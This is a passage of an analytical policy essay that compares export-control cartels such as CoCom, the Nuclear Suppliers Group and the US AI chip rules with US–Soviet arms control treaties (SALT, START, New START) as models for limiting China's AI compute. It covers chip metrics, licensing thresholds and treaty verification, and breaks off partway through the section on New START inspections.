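# Supplier export controls and bilateral arms control as models for governing US–China AI compute

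## The object of control and the two models

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes the result as the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime for such chips.

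The policy has Cold War precedents. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to communist states through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). After India's 1974 nuclear test, exporters of nuclear goods formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to agree on common conditions of sale. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, each accepted limits on their own nuclear forces through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and later the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). Some analysts argue that as China learns to make its own AI chips, export controls will become ineffective, leaving mutual, verified limits like those of SALT and START as the only option.

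### Why governments can control compute

An AI system needs data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and the finished model are information, which anyone can copy and send abroad at almost no cost. Compute depends on chips, which are physical objects that somebody has to build, ship and plug in. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) identifies four properties of compute. It is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over a chip. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a very small number of firms controlling key steps in making chips.

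The sums involved also make AI chips easier to control. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI, puts the average price of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip first shipped in 2022, at roughly $25,000 to $30,000. At the lower price, a cluster of 10,000 costs $250 million, excluding servers, networking and buildings, and leading developers use clusters several times larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world stock of AI chips around the start of 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average power consumption of New York City, so a large share of them would be hard to hide.

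Compute controls have limits. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many large systems are available remotely through cloud services, so their location does not determine who uses them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, attributes nearly a quarter of China's compute to remote access and a further fifth to smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* (2026). Running one copy of a finished model also takes far less hardware than training it. Compute controls therefore work best on industrial-scale training and large commercial services, and poorly on small users.

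Sources disagree about how the chip supply compares with nuclear material. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that no AI input is as excludable as plutonium or enriched uranium, because others can eventually acquire the know-how for chipmaking. Belfield reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by counting producers. Each of the dual-use goods on the NSG's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Belfield's count measures how concentrated the supply is now, while the AI Frontiers objection concerns how long it will stay that way.

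### From chip design to data centre

A company such as Nvidia or China's Huawei designs the chip, and another company usually fabricates it. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Huawei relies heavily on the Chinese foundry SMIC. Fabrication means printing circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. SMIC has to use older lithography machines, which can print finer patterns only through repeated exposures that slow production and raise its cost.

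An AI chip contains a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which store data and feed it to the die fast enough to keep it busy. Nvidia buys HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and from Micron of the United States. China's main producer, CXMT, is still expanding its output, and a 2026 Epoch AI comparison of Huawei with Nvidia treats HBM as the tightest constraint on Huawei's production. Packaging plants join the die and the memory into one device. Data-centre operators wire thousands of these devices together, to use themselves or rent out.

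A government can intervene at any of these stages, with different effects. Withholding finished chips reduces what the target can compute this year, while withholding lithography machines or memory reduces what it can make for itself in later years. The second effect can continue after the target has stopped buying foreign chips.

Chips differ so much in performance that raw counts mislead, and analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI uses this formula:

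H100e = number of chips × (rated 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

A chip's value in H100 equivalents (H100e) is its 8-bit performance rating divided by the H100's. Huawei's Ascend 950DT is rated at about 1,000 trillion operations per second, so a million of them equal roughly 500,000 H100e. About one and a half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal one H100e, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman, 2025). For chips with no native 8-bit floating-point mode, such as Huawei's older 910C, Epoch AI compares 16-bit ratings instead.

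H100e measures theoretical performance. Huawei sells a second version of the 950 with the same logic die and less than half the memory bandwidth. The formula scores the two alike, although the slower memory hampers text generation. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's, so totals in H100e probably overstate how well Chinese chips perform in use.

### Supplier cartels and bilateral arms control

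A supplier cartel is a group of states that make a technology and agree not to sell it to certain others, whose consent is not needed. AI Frontiers applies the term to the nuclear non-proliferation regime and adds that any such cartel depends on its members controlling something that nobody else can obtain without them. The chip controls fit this description fairly well. They began as a largely unilateral American measure, but Belfield points out that they rely on the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which take part because they share concerns about China and value their ties with Washington.

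Bilateral arms control is an agreement in which two rivals each accept limits and each can check the other.

| | Supplier cartel | Bilateral arms control |
|---|---|---|
| Whose consent it needs | The producing states; never the target | Both rivals |
| What it limits | Sales to the target. Members' own holdings stay free | Each rival's own holdings or activities |
| Who watches whom | Members watch exporters, middlemen and end users | Each rival watches the other |
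| What it requires of the rival | No cooperation, only a continuing inability to make or obtain a substitute | Willingness to accept limits and to tolerate checks on them |
| How it fails | A member breaks ranks, smugglers get through, or the target builds its own supply | One side cheats unseen, or leaves so fast that it gains a usable advantage before the other can respond (breakout) |

A recent American rule illustrates the supplier model in the left-hand column. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, 2026) reports that since 19 November 2026 the rule has covered certain data centres outside the United States that rent large amounts of advanced compute to companies headquartered in China. The operator, in a third country, must seek permission, so no Chinese official has to sign anything or admit an inspector.

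Arms control cannot work that way. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up agreements during the Cold War. Belfield recounts that the agreements of the early 1970s avoided this problem by relying on national technical means, which are satellites and other monitoring that a state carries out itself without entering the other side's territory.

Some proposals combine the two models. Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" follows the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in that only states that accept safeguards, in this case on their AI development, could import advanced chips. The importer consents, as in arms control, but only because it cannot get the chips elsewhere. The scheme therefore shares the weakness of a supplier cartel, and Belfield accepts that it would encourage smuggling and domestic supply chains.

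The choice of model depends on the government's aim. A government seeking relative advantage wants to stay ahead of its rival, whatever the absolute level of capability or risk. It will accept a more dangerous technology at home as long as the rival's version is weaker. Mutual risk reduction means lowering the risk of events that would harm both sides, such as an accident or a theft. To achieve this, a government may give up part of its lead in return for the rival's restraint.

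### Self-sufficiency and the scale gap

Self-sufficiency is the share of a country's new compute that it can make with its own chips, memory and production tools. The scale gap is the ratio between two countries' total compute, or between their yearly additions to it. Writers often mistakenly treat the two as the same.

Rising self-sufficiency does not prove that denial has failed, because denial can itself raise self-sufficiency. Suppose Northland adds 20 million H100e a year. Southland makes 1 million, entirely with its own technology, and buys another 1 million from a third country. Southland is 50 per cent self-sufficient, and the gap in new compute is 10 to 1. Northland then persuades the third country to stop selling. Southland's self-sufficiency rises to 100 per cent, though its factories make no more than before, and the gap widens to 20 to 1.

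China in 2026 is roughly comparable to Southland in scale but lacks its independence. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output that year at 880,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia, and part of Huawei's production still uses stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

The practical effect of a 20 to 1 gap depends on the size of the training run. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2×10²⁵ operations, and considers a run 10,000 times larger possible by 2030. If chips run at a third of their rated speed, Southland's 1 million H100e could repeat the GPT-4 run in about eight hours. The larger run would take Southland nearly ten years, while Northland could finish it in about six months with one year's new chips. For a government that wants relative advantage, the purpose of denial is to create that difference. But the difference would not protect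 a government worried about a danger already present in models of GPT-4's size.

### The question and three claims

Does Chinese self-sufficiency force a move from supplier cartel to bilateral arms control? The argument that it does combines three claims, and each can fail separately:

1. Denial stops working once the target can produce for itself.
2. Mutual limits then become possible.
3. The Soviet case shows such a move.

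AI Frontiers comes closest to stating the claim about denial. It argues that the dominance of a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States is temporary, that export controls give competitors a reason to find substitutes, and that a controlling country gains only time at most. Press reports from November 2026 include similar views. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, a Chinese technology researcher expects the latest restrictions to speed up the adoption of domestic chips. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* agree, though Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and one of the analysts still names the most advanced lithography machines as a bottleneck. Belfield, writing in 2024, thought an indigenous Chinese supply was years if not decades away. The claim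 depends heavily on what "produce for itself" means. If it means producing enough to close the scale gap, the claim is close to a truism. If it means being in Southland's position, suppliers have no chips left to withhold, but denial of tools may still be what keeps Southland small.

The same gap is an obstacle for the claim about mutual limits. An equal ceiling at Southland's level would require Northland to give up 95% of its output. A ceiling that preserved the existing ratio would require Southland to give up any hope of catching up, and one near Northland's level would not restrain Southland at all. Belfield also doubts that China would join an international AI agency, because of general antagonism with the United States, Western fears of espionage, and Chinese anger at the chip controls. If that anger is a real obstacle, years of export controls make a later agreement harder to reach.

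If the US stopped denying China compute, arms control would not necessarily follow. The two rivals might build without limits, or settle for technical standards bodies, which AI Frontiers prefers to anything modelled on nuclear governance. The American debate has not yet reached these options. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) sets out a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of the controls, with a middle path more likely than either.

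The timing of the Soviet precedent fits the argument about chips poorly. CoCom was in its third decade when the superpowers signed their first strategic arms agreements, and it outlasted the Soviet Union. It also restricted trade in industrial and military technology, while the treaties limited nuclear weapons that both sides already built for themselves. To support the argument, the record would have to include a case in which Soviet production made a Western embargo useless and an agreed limit on the same goods replaced it.

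## How supplier groups deny technology

Suppliers who want to keep a technology from a rival need a common list of what to withhold and a procedure for exceptions. They also have to stop middlemen and outsiders from supplying it instead. CoCom, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the American chip controls handle these tasks differently, and the amendments to their rules are a fair guide to where each one let restricted technology through.

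### CoCom's embargo by unanimous consent

CoCom operated under an informal and largely secret understanding, not a treaty. Its members met in Paris and by the end included 17 governments (the NATO states except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia). Each government promised to write the agreed restrictions into its own export law, and its own customs officers and prosecutors enforced them. The committee itself could not fine a company or punish a member.

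The members kept three lists: munitions, atomic energy, and industrial. The industrial list covered dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military applications, such as computers and machine tools. Members quarreled most over this list, because the goods had many civilian buyers in Eastern Europe and Western firms wanted the orders. For computers, the list used a numerical measure of processing speed, a forerunner of the score in today's chip rules.

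A company that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet Union applied to its own government. If that government supported the sale, it requested an exception from CoCom, the allied export control committee in Paris, where any member could veto it. For less sensitive listed goods, a government could approve the sale itself. Changes to the lists also required unanimity. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States vetoed nearly all exceptions for the Soviet Union for most of the 1980s. But the veto could not stop a government that read a list entry narrowly and never brought the case to the committee, and it did not apply to neutral countries such as Sweden and Austria, which were not members. The United States tried to close these gaps by requiring its permission for the re-export of American goods and technology.

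By the mid-1970s some American officials suspected that they were controlling the wrong things. A Pentagon advisory task force led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, wrote *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report. It argued that a buyer of a finished product gets only that product, while a buyer of design and manufacturing know-how can keep making and improving it for years. The most dangerous transfers were therefore those that involved teaching, such as turnkey factories, joint ventures and licences that came with training. The task force advised governments to focus controls on know-how and on "keystone" equipment, the machines that complete a production line, and said they could relax controls on most finished goods, except those with direct military value.

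Congress adopted much of this in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which required the Defense Department to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies. CoCom's members adopted only part of it. They paid more attention to manufacturing technology in the 1980s but kept long lists of products, partly because customs officers can inspect shipped goods but not training courses.

The Bucy argument fits chipmaking tools well, since a lithography machine is keystone equipment in the task force's sense. It fits AI chips less well. A Chinese company that buys an Nvidia chip learns little about how to manufacture one, so the sale is harmless by Bucy's main test. But the company can use the chip to train AI systems for years, and the chip's performance is what the United States wants to withhold. AI chips therefore fall under Bucy's exception for products that matter in themselves, and a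 government that follows his reasoning would have to control both the chips and the tools.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group's sales under safeguards

The NSG's published guidelines are not legally binding either. Each of its 48 participating governments applies them through its own licensing system, and the group makes decisions by consensus. The Soviet Union belonged from the start, Russia is still a member, and China joined in 2004.

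The guidelines have two parts, each with its own list. Part 1 contains the trigger list of items made especially for nuclear use: reactors, nuclear fuel, and plants and equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Exporting any of them "triggers" safeguards, the accounting checks and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to confirm that nobody has diverted material to weapons. The buyer's government must also promise peaceful use, protect the material physically and ask before passing it on. Since 1992 the suppliers have required states without recognised nuclear-weapon status to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, not just the item sold, though the group exempted India from this condition in 2008.

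The group added Part 2 in 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. It covers dual-use goods such as precision machine tools, high-strength steel and carbon fibre. Industry buys these in large quantities for ordinary purposes, so the suppliers do not demand safeguards for each sale. They agree to refuse a licence if the goods would go to a nuclear explosive programme or an uninspected fuel-cycle plant, or if the risk of diversion is too high.

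A refusal has little effect if the buyer can go to another country. A government that refuses a dual-use licence therefore notifies the other suppliers, and they agree to consult it before approving an essentially identical sale. This is weaker than CoCom's veto because the second government may still approve the sale after consulting, but it does so knowing about the earlier refusal. The notifications also give all the suppliers a shared record of the buyer's failed attempts.

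### The American chip controls since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the US export controls on chips and has revised them repeatedly since October 2022. Most revisions closed loopholes in the previous version, but two, in May 2025 and January 2026, loosened the controls.

The first rule, issued in October 2022, covered chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips running at 600 gigabytes per second or more. *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (Mondaq, 2022) reports that the rule also covered chipmaking equipment and restricted what Americans could do for certain semiconductor work in China. The restriction on Americans is close to Bucy's advice, because engineers carry know-how with them. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, explicitly stated relative advantage as a policy aim when he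 said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible".

Nvidia responded to the first rule with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but otherwise much the same processing power as the restricted chips. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link test. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) describes its replacement, a measure of performance density, which is the processing score divided by the area of the chip. Without this measure, a buyer could have assembled a restricted amount of compute from many small chips that each scored below the limit. The revision also covered companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operated, so a subsidiary abroad could not buy chips that its parent could not. It extended licensing to about 40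 countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS presumed approval of applications for most of those countries, and denial for China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The changes took effect on 17 November 2023, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

In December 2024, BIS turned from finished chips to the means of making them. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists eight new and eight revised entries on the control list, covering high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment and related software and technology. BIS also claimed jurisdiction over more foreign-made goods through foreign direct product rules, which subject an item to American law if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. A memory chip made in Korea can therefore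 fall under American law even if it never enters the United States. BIS exempted chipmaking equipment exported from certain countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which both had their own controls.

The diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, extended licensing to the whole world, with easier terms for close allies. It also controlled some AI models' weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) for the first time. According to JD Supra, companies headquartered in favoured countries could qualify for a "universal" authorisation to build data centres in most of the world, while companies from most other countries could seek only a national one. Industry and allied governments objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, though it did not formally repeal it for another year and a half.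 HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports that data centres proliferated in the meantime in places such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent the chips they were not allowed to buy.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. The exporter must certify that the sale will not make American customers wait longer, and that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese customer must screen its own users, and the application must list remote users based in China and six other countries. The change covers only exports from the United States to users in China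 or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chip for a data centre in a third country still faces a presumption of denial.

Under the relaxed controls, the United States approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee and cited by HeadTopics. If most were H200s, they would provide about as much compute as the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. Some of the approved chips may not have been delivered, but US licensing decisions may have affected China's supply more than Huawei's factories did in those six months.

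The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, finally repealed the diffusion rule and addressed trade through third countries. Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion to China, now need a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that recipients with an American parent company are exempt as long as the supplier reports the product, quantity, parties and destination each month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved entities.

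The other part applies worldwide and concerns rented compute. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. If the data centre cannot or will not give enough information about its customers, that counts against the supplier. The rule also applies after delivery, so an operator that bought its chips legally must get a licence before using them to serve Chinese customers on that scale. Operators already serving such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect to continue. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt.

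HeadTopics reports that the administration blacklisted Megaspeed a week later. The Singapore cloud company had been under investigation for two years over suspected diversion to China. BIS is taking comments on the rule until mid-January 2027, so the terms may still change.

### Which chips the rules catch

BIS calls its score total processing performance (TPP). For each type of arithmetic that a chip supports, the calculation is:

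TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

A chip's score is the highest result of multiplying its operations per second by the bit length of those operations. (The regulation also multiplies by two because it counts a multiplication and an addition as one step, but manufacturers' data sheets already count them as two.) Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from looking more powerful just because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores the same as one that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

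Since October 2023, data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more have needed a licence. Chips that score from 2,400 up to that limit are also controlled if their density is at least 1.6 points per square millimetre, and chips that score from 1,600 up to 2,400 are controlled if their density is at least 3.2. The January 2026 rule limits case-by-case review to chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

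Nvidia's published ratings for three of its chips give these results:

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Treatment for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below the general thresholds |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Licence needed, case-by-case review |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Licence needed, presumption of denial |

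The H20 scores 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. Its die area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia plainly designed the chip around the rule, and gave it fast memory, which neither the score nor the H100e formula counts. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 would need a licence anyway, citing its memory and link speeds. Exporters can use a published threshold to check what they may sell, but designers can also use it to build chips that fall just below it, so BIS has had to keep the option of intervening chip by chip.

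The H200 scores more than three times the basic limit, and the relaxation of January 2026 depends entirely on the upper limit. BIS seems to have set that upper limit with particular products in mind. AMD rates the MI325X at about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 20,920 points, just 80 below the limit. The B200 exceeds the limits on both score and bandwidth. On the same measure, Huawei's Ascend 950DT scores about 8,000, half as much as an H200, so Chinese buyers with a licence can import a chip that is about twice as fast on paper as Huawei's.

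An H100 scores the same as an H200, so one H100e is worth 15,832 points. The 12-million-point limit on rented compute therefore equals about 758 H100e. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure, about 750 chips. This is a low limit for a training cluster. With chips running at a third of their rated speed, a data centre just below the limit would need about 15 months to repeat the training of GPT-4. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the abandoned diffusion rule would have let companies export more than twice this limit without a licence, as a low-volume order. The remote-access rule adds together "linked" data centres that pool their resources, but apparently not unconnected sites. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips at each of many sites, which would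 be awkward for training one large model but practical for serving a finished one to customers.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

| | CoCom | NSG | American chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier governments | 17 by the end | 48, including Russia and China | Mainly the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea |
| Legal force | Informal agreement, applied through national law | Published guidelines, applied through national law | American regulations, which also claim authority over foreign companies |
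| Consent of other suppliers | Any member can block an exception | Consensus on the guidelines; consultation after a refusal | Sought for chipmaking tools, not required for the American rules |
| Who is denied | Communist states | Buyers that refuse safeguards or pose a risk of diversion | China and other embargoed countries |

Having few chip suppliers makes denial easier, because denial fails if even one capable maker sells. Suppose each maker of an item independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it from the target. Denial then holds 86 per cent of the time with three makers, 74 per cent with six and only 5 per cent with 59. Belfield's range for the NSG's dual-use goods is six to 59 makers, and the upper end for many steps in the AI chip supply chain is three. Real makers are not independent, since one government may license several of them and the NSG uses notices of refusal to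 make suppliers act together. Still, the small number of makers is why Washington can attempt with a handful of partners what the NSG needs dozens of governments to do. It also means that much depends on each partner. If the Netherlands stopped cooperating on lithography, no other supplier's refusal would make up for it.

The United States has dealt with this dependence partly by agreement and partly by extending its own law. In 2024 it exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had equivalent rules, which is fairly close to CoCom practice. The November 2026 rule is more coercive. According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export-control status. It can also add countries to the list of five. Holland & Knight point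 out that chip designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify for one of the rule's standard authorisations, so the burden does not fall only on suspected middlemen.

American law may not give BIS the authority that the rule requires. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to tell cloud companies that providing computing capacity was not an export, and that it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill. A court could therefore strike down the controls on rented compute while leaving those on shipments in place. BIS (2026) said the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government. CoCom's restrictions were formally weaker, but every member had agreed to them.

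The more important difference from the NSG is whether the target can do anything to end the denial. The NSG does not single out particular countries, and China, the target of the chip controls, is a member. A state that gives up nuclear weapons and accepts inspections can buy reactors. CoCom offered communist states no comparable bargain, and neither do the chip rules, under which China could not earn the right to buy a B200 by accepting inspections of its data centres.

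The licence conditions of January 2026 look a little like safeguards, since they include laboratory tests and lists of users. But the laboratory only checks that the chip is no better than the exporter claims, and nobody checks what model the customer trains on it. The conditions also cap sales at half the American volume. This has no nuclear equivalent, because the NSG does not limit how many reactors a safeguarded country may buy. The cap is meant to keep China's supply of the chip below America's, and BIS states in the rule that it aims to ensure the destination's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. In this respect the chip controls are much closer to CoCom. Anyone who uses the NSG's record to predict that they will succeed would need to explain why a country that cannot earn access would behave like one that can.

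Both CoCom and the NSG relied on governments to control their own exporters. The chip rules rely more on American technology having been used somewhere in making an item. For now, that lets Washington apply its rules far beyond the United States. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export rules, on the ground that Huawei had probably made them with American technology. BIS could not make that claim about a Chinese chip made entirely with Chinese tools, software and memory.

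## How arms control treaties limit and verify

Export controls could not limit the missiles that the Soviet Union built at home. To agree on limits, the United States and the Soviet Union first had to choose something that each could count inside the other's territory. Much of the detail in later treaties addresses gaps left by that choice.

### SALT I and the launcher freeze

The first round of SALT produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles. The five-year Interim Agreement limited missile launchers, meaning the silos of land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and the launch tubes of submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs).

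Satellites could count launchers such as missile silos, which are large, take many months to dig, and cannot move. Warheads were harder to count because a warhead fits in a truck, and a missile with three warheads looks the same from above as a missile with one. According to the State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, officials had done intensive research into verifying limits without access to the other side's territory.

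The agreement barred both sides from starting new ICBM silos after 1 July 1972. Its text gives no number for either side's existing silos, and the Soviet figure in the table is an estimate, as the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) notes.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 (including some under construction) |
| SLBM launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
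| SLBM launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |

A side could exceed its starting number of launchers at sea only by dismantling an older launcher for each new one. The Soviet Union's starting total was 2,358 launchers, 38 per cent more than America's 1,710.

Washington could accept this because it led in areas the agreement did not count. It had more long-range bombers, and it was fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. The freeze also required little sacrifice from the United States, which had not increased its missile force since 1967. The Soviet Union was adding some 200 ICBMs a year and, at that pace, would have added another 1,000 over five more years.

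Limiting launchers did not limit the number of warheads they could carry. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that both sides could still put multiple warheads (MIRVs) on their missiles and enlarge their bomber forces. In the 1970s the United States put Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, into 550 silos, and Poseidon missiles, with about ten each, into 496 submarine tubes. Those 1,046 launchers could then carry roughly 6,600 warheads, although the number of launchers had not changed.

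Soviet missiles were bigger, so they had even more room for additional warheads. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, an official told the president that Soviet ICBMs had four times the throw-weight (the load a missile can deliver) of American ones. The official said that with American technology they could in theory carry about 12,000 warheads, but thought this unlikely.

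The negotiators also tried to limit missile size. The two sides agreed not to enlarge silos by more than 10 to 15 per cent or convert silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but they never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The American delegation recorded its own definition, which did not bind the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union later replaced many of its SS-11 missiles with the much larger SS-19, which carried six warheads, and could claim that this complied with the letter of the agreement.

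### Counting what satellites cannot see

In 1974 the United States tried to offset the unequal launcher numbers by negotiating a larger allowance of MIRVed missiles for itself. An American official told a press briefing that year that this had stalled because nobody could say how many extra launchers a given advantage in MIRVs was worth, especially with both sides about to deploy new weapons (transcript, Ford Library Museum). At Vladivostok that November, the two leaders agreed instead to equal limits of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each side, of which 1,320 could be MIRV systems (Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

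SALT II, signed in 1979, set a separate ceiling on MIRVed missiles, so each side needed a way to recognise them. The treaty relied on flight tests, which each side could observe from ships, aircraft and ground stations. Once a side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, whatever it actually carried. The rule also covered launchers. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for single-warhead missiles looked much like silos for MIRVed ones, and the Soviet Union agreed to count them all as MIRVed. These rules deliberately overcount, so a side loses some of its allowance, but its rival doesn't have to inspect the missiles to see how many warheads they carry.

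The United States never ratified SALT II, though both governments broadly kept to it until 1986. START I, signed in 1991, kept SALT II's method of counting a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile. It also addressed missile size, which the earlier limits had left open, by capping the total throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles at 3,600 tonnes (State Department, *START Treaty*).

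New START, signed in 2010, dropped attribution for missiles. Its parties counted the re-entry vehicles actually on each missile, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* sets out the limits for each side:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, deployed or not

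New START let each side choose its own mix of forces within the treaty's limits, according to the text in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*.

Bombers remained an exception, because each deployed bomber counted as one warhead. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) called this a "fake" counting rule. If a country has 60 bombers with ten weapons available for each, those 600 weapons count as only 60 towards the limit of 1,550. That leaves room for 1,490 missile warheads, so the country could declare 1,550 warheads but use 2,090. One practical reason for the rule is that bombers normally carry no nuclear weapons in peacetime, so an inspector who counted the weapons aboard would find none. Bombers also take hours to reach a target that a missile can hit in about 30 minutes, so negotiators worried less about their use in a surprise attack.

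### From satellites to inspectors

In both 1972 agreements, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of monitoring, chiefly satellites, and not to use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The State Department (1972) told President Nixon that the first promise would, for example, rule out interference with a satellite in orbit. The ban on concealment exempted existing building and repair practices, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could continue to. This exemption worried the American delegation, which stated for the record its particular concern about the places where submarines were fitting out or at berth.

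SALT II extended the ban on concealment to missile tests. A missile under test radios measurements back to its designers, and the other side can listen in to learn the missile's weight and number of warheads. The treaty prohibited encrypting these signals when doing so would impede verification. The two sides also exchanged agreed figures for their own forces, which Soviet negotiators had refused to provide during SALT I.

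The Soviet Union first accepted regular on-site inspection in the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. START I extended inspection to long-range forces, and New START simplified the procedure. Under New START, the parties exchanged a full database of their forces every six months, listing the missiles, launchers and bombers at each base. Each missile and bomber had a unique identification number. When one moved, changed status or left service, its owner notified the other side, usually within days. The parties had exchanged more than 25,000 of these notifications by 2023.

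The identification numbers make a declaration much easier to test. If an inspector sees a missile whose number is missing from the database or is listed at a different location, that is evidence of a false declaration, even if nobody has counted the other missiles. Without the numbers, seeing a missile at a base would show only that the base had at least one.

The treaties also set up commissions where the parties could raise doubts about compliance. In the ABM Treaty's Standing Consultative Commission, one side could raise something its satellites had seen and the other could explain it. New START had a similar Bilateral Consultative Commission. Neither commission could rule on violations or impose penalties, and they could do little beyond clearing up misunderstandings between governments that wanted to keep the agreement.

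### What 18 inspections a year can detect

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could take place at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and up to eight at sites that held only non-deployed equipment, such as storage depots. Inspectors could check the number of warheads on a missile only during the first kind of inspection.

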